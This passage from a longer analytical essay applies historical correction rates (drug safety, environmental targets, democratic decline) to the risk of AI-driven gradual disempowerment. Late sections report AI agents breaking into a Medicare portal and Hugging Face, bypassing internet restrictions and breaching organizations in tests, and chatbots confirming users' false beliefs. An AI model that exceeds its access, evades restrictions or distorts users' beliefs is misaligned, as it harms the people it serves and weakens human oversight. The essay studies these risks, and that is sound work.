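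According to Medical Xpress (2017), the researchers followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found 123 safety events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals. These events affected 71 of the drugs (32 percent). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and ten years after approval 31 percent of the drugs had been affected.

The cohort gives a rate of safety events, unlike the list of withdrawn drugs, because it also includes the 151 drugs with no safety event. A list of withdrawals would include only three of the 71 drugs for which the FDA announced a new risk.

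Cohort studies elsewhere also find low withdrawal rates. *How safe are new drugs?* followed the 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 and found that 22, or 4.2 percent, later left the market, 19 of them clearly for safety reasons.

The rate of safety actions after approval depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2018, found that 69 percent had safety-related label changes. Only 14.5 percent had a serious one, such as a boxed warning, and none was withdrawn. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* also reports 69 percent, for 52 cancer drugs, because it includes new warnings of any kind. Counting only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, as Downing and colleagues did, would give at most 12 of the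 52, or 23 percent.

The measured rate also depends on which country's records a researcher uses. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* followed 185 medicines approved for the European Union from 2001 to 2010 and checked for warnings or withdrawals in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain. At least one of the four countries acted on 53 medicines, or 29 percent, but all four acted on only 17. France's regulator issued warnings for 50 medicines, or 27 percent, and Spain's for 21, or 11 percent.

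The overlap between the four regulators' warnings gives a rough estimate of how many medicines they all missed. Five medicines had a warning in only one country and six had warnings in two, so a standard capture-recapture formula gives about two missed medicines (5² divided by 2 × 6). That is probably too low, because European regulators share reports of side effects and so tend to miss the same things.

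### Harms that a cohort misses

A cohort includes every drug, but it can record a side effect only after somebody has noticed it. According to The Hospitalist, most trials that the FDA bases its approvals on enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect strikes one patient in 2,000 and 500 people take the drug in a trial, the chance that none of them will have it is nearly four in five. After approval, detection depends largely on doctors reporting what they see, and Onakpoya and colleagues cite a review that found doctors seldom report side effects serious enough to put patients in the hospital.

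Side effects that resemble common illnesses are particularly easy to miss, as the deaths from soot were. The 151 drugs without a safety event therefore include both drugs without serious unknown risks and drugs whose risks nobody has found. If the FDA had found a new risk in only two-thirds of the drugs that had one, the true share of drugs with such a risk would be 48 percent instead of 32.

Some of the warnings may be false alarms. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, a drug approved in 2006 to help people stop smoking, because of reports of depression and suicidal behavior. It removed the warning in 2016 after a large trial found no significant increase in such problems. A cohort study that counts every new boxed warning as a safety event includes this one.

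The 32 percent is therefore a rate of discovery, not correction. A correction rate would require knowing how many of the 71 drugs went on to injure far fewer patients. A label does not guarantee that, because doctors may keep prescribing the drug as before.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The table brings together the main counts.

| List | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 environmental goals | Significant progress | 4 of 90 (4%) |
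| Same | At least some progress | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| 20 Aichi targets | Every element achieved | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Same | At least one element achieved | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 60 elements of the Aichi targets | Achieved | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Same | Achieved or some progress | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Six policy areas covered by treaties | Intended effect on average | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 164 sectors in 41 countries | A large, sudden fall in emissions | At most 69 of 164 (42%) |
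| 462 withdrawn medicines | Withdrawn in at least one country | 462 of 462 (100%) |
| Same | Withdrawn worldwide | 43 of 462 (9%) |
| 222 new drugs in the United States | A new risk announced | 71 of 222 (32%) |
| Same | Withdrawn | 3 of 222 (1%) |
| 528 new drugs in Canada | Withdrawn | 22 of 528 (4%) |

Much of the difference between the rates comes from how strict the test is. The Aichi figures range from 0 to 75 percent for the same governments over the same ten years, and the figures for democratic recoveries vary in the same way. Rates from two fields are comparable only if the tests are about equally strict.

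The rates also differ because failure means something different for goals than for drugs. Governments that make no progress on a goal have failed, but a drug with no safety event may be safe, so a low rate of withdrawals can be good news. Averaging the 30 percent of Aichi targets that governments partially achieved with the 32 percent of drugs that turned out to have a new risk would therefore be meaningless, even though the figures are close.

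Some of the gap is probably real. A national regulator does not need other countries' permission to order a company to change a label or stop selling a drug. Reducing overfishing or carbon emissions takes cooperation among many governments, which can free-ride on one another. Companies resist in both cases, but a drug company usually has other products to sell, while a coal company may have nothing else. None of these counts measured how hard the problems were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

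Governments set goals only for problems they already recognize. The 90 goals and the 20 targets therefore leave out unnoticed harms, so their success rates are probably too high.

Problems that countries have already solved are missing too. London's deadly coal smogs ended in the 1960s, after Parliament restricted the burning of coal, and nobody writes international goals about them now. Governments mostly set goals for problems that have resisted earlier efforts, so the success rates may be lower than the rate for all the harms that governments have ever recognized. An estimate from a list of such goals applies mainly to harms that governments have noticed but not yet solved.

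## What a correction rate says about AI-driven disempowerment

The counts of declining democracies, environmental goals, treaties and medicines leave out AI. A forecaster who applies one of them to AI-driven disempowerment has to decide which past harms disempowerment most resembles, how long people would have to correct it, and how much weight to give a rate taken from other harms.

A correction rate describes harms that are already doing damage, but most of the feared loss of influence to AI lies in the future. People may still prevent that loss, as Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but nobody has measured how often people prevent slow harms. If they don't prevent it, a correction rate may help estimate whether people who have begun to lose influence would win it back.

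### Which past harms it resembles

The widest choice is all recognized slow harms. Nobody has counted these, so suppose societies correct half of them within 50 years, roughly what the Kaplan–Meier method gave for ten invented harms.

A narrower choice is to count only harms that need international agreement to correct. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to do this. Countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence would give up some economic growth, and if other countries did not follow, the strongest economies could end up in the places where people had lost the most influence. That is a free-rider problem like climate change, and governments have a poor record on such problems.

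But the comparison may be too gloomy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, and that they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The Aichi targets, by contrast, required action from nearly 200 countries. Treaties among a few countries also seem to work better than treaties among hundreds, so an AI agreement between the United States and China might be more likely to succeed than the environmental record suggests.

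The third choice is harms that weaken the institutions that would correct them. Among measured cases, the closest are declines that began in democracies.

| Class | Nearest count | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All recognized slow harms | None | 50% in 50 years (assumed) |
| Harms that need international agreement | 90 environmental goals, significant progress | 4% |
| Same | 20 Aichi targets, achieved in full or in part | 0–30% |
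| Harms that weaken their correctors | Democracies that halted a decline before breaking down | 11% |
| Same | Those, plus democracies that broke down and returned | About 57% |

The choice of class can therefore change the estimate more than tenfold, and so can the definition of success within a class. The case for using the third class depends on how AI would affect the people trying to correct the harm.

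### Harms that weaken their correctors

Most slow harms leave people about as able to correct them as before. Ozone thinning did not make it harder for governments to sign a treaty. Some harms enrich people who then resist correction. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. But the governments that eventually taxed cigarettes still needed smokers' votes, taxes and work.

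Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that need. They discuss three ways in which states depend on people:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reasons to keep them educated, productive and willing to pay. Governments that live on oil money depend on their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI produced most of the output, and therefore most of the tax revenue, many more governments could be in that position.
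- **Force.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a ruler who badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or a revolt. Autonomous weapons would not have relatives in the crowd, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.
- **Law.** Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply rules. If AI systems wrote and interpreted laws too complex for people to follow, citizens would find it harder to challenge them.

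The oil states are only suggestive evidence. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive oil wealth. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to repair another can weaken the first. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government regulates AI-made content to protect public debate, it would gain more control over what people hear about the government. Either remedy could be worth having, but it would leave people with less power to fix the next problem.

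Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that government institutions attend to visible crises over hidden structural risks. In this account, each crisis uses up money and expert staff until the institution can no longer plan far ahead. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and they lose the skill to question it.

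Like AI-driven disempowerment, declines of democracy weaken the people who could reverse them. V-Dem's data also include the countries that failed to recover, which makes democratic decline the closest comparison that anyone has measured. The comparison is closer still if *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is right that the more likely outcome is that a small group of owners, executives and officials gains extreme power while everyone else loses influence.

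Some differences between the two cases suggest that the democratic recovery rates are too high for AI. Autocrats still need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and citizens have often used that need to force a change, but AI might remove it. Foreign armies also restored several of the democracies in V-Dem's data, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, which would leave no one outside to help. Jedlička doubts it will be global because the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results.

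Another difference suggests that the democratic rates are too low. An autocrat wants power and fights to keep it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that can happen without anyone intending it. Even the people at the top might want to stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI systems to warn them. That objection is weaker for everyone else's loss of influence, because those leaders could gain from it.

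### How much time people would have

A rate of 50 percent in 50 years says little about the next ten. If an uncorrected harm has the same chance of correction every year, the share of harms that societies have corrected after t years is

1 − 0.5^(t/50)

If societies correct 50 percent of slow harms within 50 years, and the chance of correction is the same every year, that chance is about 1.4 percent a year. Societies would then correct about 13 percent of the harms within 10 years and 24 percent within 20. Someone who took 50 percent as the chance of correcting AI-driven disempowerment within a decade would overstate it almost fourfold. If disempowerment is one of the hard harms, of which societies correct 10 percent in 50 years, the chance would be about 2 percent within 10 years and 4 percent within 20.

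If the chance of correction is the same every year, the starting date doesn't matter, which helps because that date is unclear. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025, but they trace similar ideas to Paul Christiano, who warned of a slow-rolling catastrophe in 2019, and to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that evolutionary development might erode humanity's core values.

The chance of correction may not be constant, though. It might start at zero and rise steadily as scientists collect evidence and campaigners organize. In that case, if societies still correct half the harms within 50 years, they correct only 3 percent in the first 10 years and about 10 percent in the first 20. If the chance is instead three times as high in the first decade as afterward, they correct 26 percent in 10 years and 33 percent in 20.

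The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe suggests that the chance of correction falls over time, because people lose the means of correction as the harm advances. This matters for the advice that work on the problem can wait. In the falling-chance case, a harm still uncorrected after ten years has only a 9 percent chance of correction in the next ten, compared with 26 percent in the first ten.

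Forecasts of the time available differ widely. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

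Neither date is a forecast of when people would lose the ability to correct the harm. That could happen earlier, since companies and governments might hand important decisions to AI that still can't do every job, or much later, since large institutions change slowly. Sahoo offers one of the few estimates of the delay. In his simulation, human institutions governed with the help of AGI decline past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. He built the simulation's equations to represent his own argument, so the results show what follows if he is right but are not evidence that he is.

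The table combines the forecasts, using the constant yearly chance. The last column shows the case where societies respond to AI twice as fast as they did to past harms.

| When people lose the means of correction | Years from 2026 | Corrected by then | Corrected if responses are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When general AI arrives, by the Metaculus date | 6 | 8% | 15% |
| 15–20 years after that | 21–26 | 25–30% | 44–51% |
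| When AGI arrives, by the median expert's date | 24 | 28% | 49% |
| 25–35 years after that | 49–59 | 49–56% | 74–81% |

All these figures are somewhat generous, because they count every year from now on, including years in which there may be little damage to correct. They also start from the assumed 50 percent.

### Whether people respond faster to faster harms

An optimist can object that the time a society takes to correct a harm should be measured against the harm's speed, not in years. People may have taken decades to act on smoking because the deaths built up over decades, and a harm that moves five times as fast may get a response five times as fast. The objection gets some support from David Rejeski's rule of thumb that changes slower than 2 or 3 percent a year stay off the political agenda. A rapid loss of jobs or influence would easily exceed that rate.

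For a 50 percent chance of correction within ten years, however, responses would have to be five times as fast as in the past, and some parts of a response are hard to speed up. Elections come every few years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in 2021, governments and the European Parliament agreed on the final text in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages after that. This was quick for a law of its size, and only one bloc had to agree. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture, where societies learned slowly and painfully to deal with spam, online radicalization and addictive social media, and where AI could produce new versions of these problems faster than people learn to recognize them.

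People may also not recognize a fast harm as a harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the economy booms and people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. Rising incomes would then be the most visible trend, and few people would see an emergency.

### Whether AI would help people correct the harm

The second objection to using past rates is that earlier generations had no AI to help them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines everyone having an AI that represents their political interests, and millions of systems working around the clock on how to make AI serve people better. If those systems were already fairly trustworthy, they could improve the next ones, and so on. Kulveit and colleagues also propose some of this, including AI delegates that speak for people and better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

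AI tools could raise the yearly chance of correction far above anything in the historical record. But opponents of a correction would have AI too, and probably more of it. A company that profits from replacing workers can pay for better lobbying than the workers can, and a government can use the same technology to monitor its critics. So the effect on the correction rate depends on which side gains more from AI, not just on how powerful it is.

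The notes also contain the best argument against their objection. In a scenario meant to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, many people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most customers dismiss those systems' warnings as an attack on their way of life. Few people would then ask for good advice, even though it would be available.

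Early evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or replacing their judgment. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and which companies use to train chatbots. Although it was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. People's short-term approval would therefore be a poor guide for building an AI that protects their long-term influence, although some users may want to defer to it.

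### Whether resistance would change the outcome

The third objection is Jedlička's claim that people will push back. Besides the strikes and riots, he relies on reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel that a freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it. He also expects politics to divide. Workers and firms that live off the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence to it. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives.

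However, past correction rates already reflect resistance. Nearly every corrected harm had campaigners against it, and so did many uncorrected ones. Raising the estimated chance of correction because people will resist AI counts resistance twice, unless it will be stronger or more effective than usual. Jedlička gives reasons to expect this, such as the skills of the workers affected and the feeling that AI intrudes on things only humans should do. But he also predicts a loyalist bloc, which is a reason to expect the opposite, because many people would have a personal stake in defending the industry.

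He also says the timing of major upheavals is very hard to predict. Society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time and then erupt without warning. An eruption would help only if it came while people could still win, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make successful protest harder over time. Resistance therefore makes smooth disempowerment less likely, as Jedlička says, but it adds less to the chance of a lasting correction.

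### What people have noticed so far

The current record of AI harms, like lists of older harms, contains only what someone noticed. The study by Sharma and colleagues is unusually useful because they looked for harm before anyone complained. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, without reading them individually, and looked for chats in which the AI might give a user false beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

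The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one type of case, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories about secret surveillance and treated technical glitches as proof. Software development made up about 40 percent of use and rarely showed any problem, but about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk.

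The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm, not just risk. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They found no confirmed case of a user taking on a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs.

The last result shows how harms can go unnoticed. The evidence for such a case would usually be a user expressing regret in the same conversation, but someone who has fully adopted the chatbot's values has no regret to express, and someone who regrets the advice a month later may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound. To protect privacy, they also studied each conversation separately, although they think small effects compound over many conversations. A slow change in one person over two years of daily use would not appear in their data.

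They did find that, in conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with at least a moderate risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Transcripts also can't show what users would have believed or done without a chatbot. The study measures what happens to individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence over whole institutions. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, and the later one connects the two ideas. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone but their work reflects the users' values less faithfully, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

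Even a single, sudden event can go unnoticed for weeks, as an incident in Australia shows. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon.

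The Australian government did not detect the break-in itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. The public learned of the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI had kept records, searched them and told the agency. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

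Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research group, found three more episodes from May and June in which agents probed websites for weaknesses. Transluce saw no evidence that any of these attempts succeeded and linked only two of them directly to OpenAI's agents.

Unlike a slow harm, a break-in such as the Medicare one happens on a particular day and leaves traces in a computer log. The gradual transfer of decisions to AI has no such day, and the companies with the best evidence about it often profit from it. People will therefore probably take longer to notice it.

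Some of that delay is avoidable. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of economic output that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They note that wages and other payments for work have stayed near 60 percent of American output for over a century. Publishing a baseline now would make it harder for people in 2040 to treat a much lower share for workers as normal.

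### What the laboratories' pauses show

AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks after its models breached real organizations during tests. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after one of its agents got around internet restrictions.

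These pauses count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But each followed an identifiable incident that security staff could investigate, and none was a response to AI gradually replacing people's work or judgment. Some lasted weeks and others had no fixed end. Under the rules proposed earlier, a correction must halve a harm and keep it there for ten years.

The pattern fits Sahoo's argument that institutions respond to visible crises and neglect slow ones. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies know how to fix a security hole but nobody knows how to fix a gradual loss of influence. Both explanations suggest the pauses are weak evidence about slow harms.

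Slower AI development could still help indirectly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress. By the constant-chance calculation, extending the time available from 6 years to 16 would raise the chance of correction from 8 to 20 percent, even if the companies slowed down only because they feared hacking. A pause of a few weeks would hardly change that chance.

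### How far the rate should move an estimate

Suppose that, before looking at any history, one person puts the chance that people would correct AI-driven disempowerment at 60 percent, and another puts it at 20 percent. Each holds the view about as firmly as if it came from ten observed cases, so the first starts with 6 corrections in 10 and the second with 2 in 10. They then learn that democracies halted 9 of about 82 declines before breaking down. If those cases were independent and just like the AI case, each person could add them to their original ten. The first would then have 15 corrections in 92 cases, or 16 percent, and the second 11 in 92, or 12 percent.

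But the 82 cases are not independent. Countries influence their neighbors, and a war or economic crisis can push many at once in the same direction. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated. If declines came in waves of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the 82 cases would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones.

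The 15 democratic cases also differ somewhat from the AI case. Someone who thought each was only a fifth as informative about AI as a true AI case would count them as 3.

| How the record counts | Starting at 60% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 20% |
| As 3 cases | 49% | 18% |
| As 15 cases | 31% | 15% |
| As 82 cases | 16% | 12% |

With the heaviest discount, the optimist should lower the estimate by 11 points, and the pessimist should hardly change it. The discounts are a matter of judgment, but they keep people from treating 82 related cases as independent. The Aichi record deserves an even larger discount because the same governments pursued all 20 targets in the same ten years, which makes it closer to one case than to 20. A list made by collecting successful corrections should not change anyone's estimate, however long it is.

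The two would also have to agree on what they were estimating. Someone who thinks people could recover their influence even after losing most of it should replace the 9 in 82 with the 57 percent that includes later recoveries. The same calculation would then barely change the optimist's estimate and would raise the pessimist's.

### Arguing from the mechanism

Some people will conclude that no past class of cases fits and that we can only argue about how disempowerment would work. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this view. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. Every society in the historical record has needed human labor, so the record has no example of what happens when that need disappears. If this is right, even the democratic rates come from societies where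 the need for human labor was a safeguard, which the AI case would lack.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues from the mechanism but reaches a different conclusion. If AI does all the work, income goes to the owners of capital, who are humans. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems could drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people might lose influence to the few who own a great deal, but humans as a group would stay rich and could use their wealth to steer politics and culture.

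The main disagreement is whether ownership would protect people who are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost to other people, who then owned the wealth, so the example fits a shift of power among humans better than a loss of power by all humans.

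Both sides also use past cases when they argue about mechanisms. Writers chose the oil states, the aristocracy and the tobacco lobby to make particular points, so survivorship bias and selection on the outcome can affect these arguments as easily as they affect a list of corrected harms. An argument with many steps can also seem more certain than it is. If a story needs five things to happen and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to a story in which people notice the harm, agree on its cause, organize, pass a law and enforce it.

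A researcher could therefore break the mechanism into parts and count past cases for each part. For example, how often have governments cut political rights after they stopped depending on their citizens' taxes? How often have people kept their legal protections after their work lost its value? How often have soldiers refused to fire on protesters, and did the government fall when they did? The past cases for each question resemble one part of the AI case more closely than any set of past cases resembles the whole, and historians could list them without first looking at how they ended.
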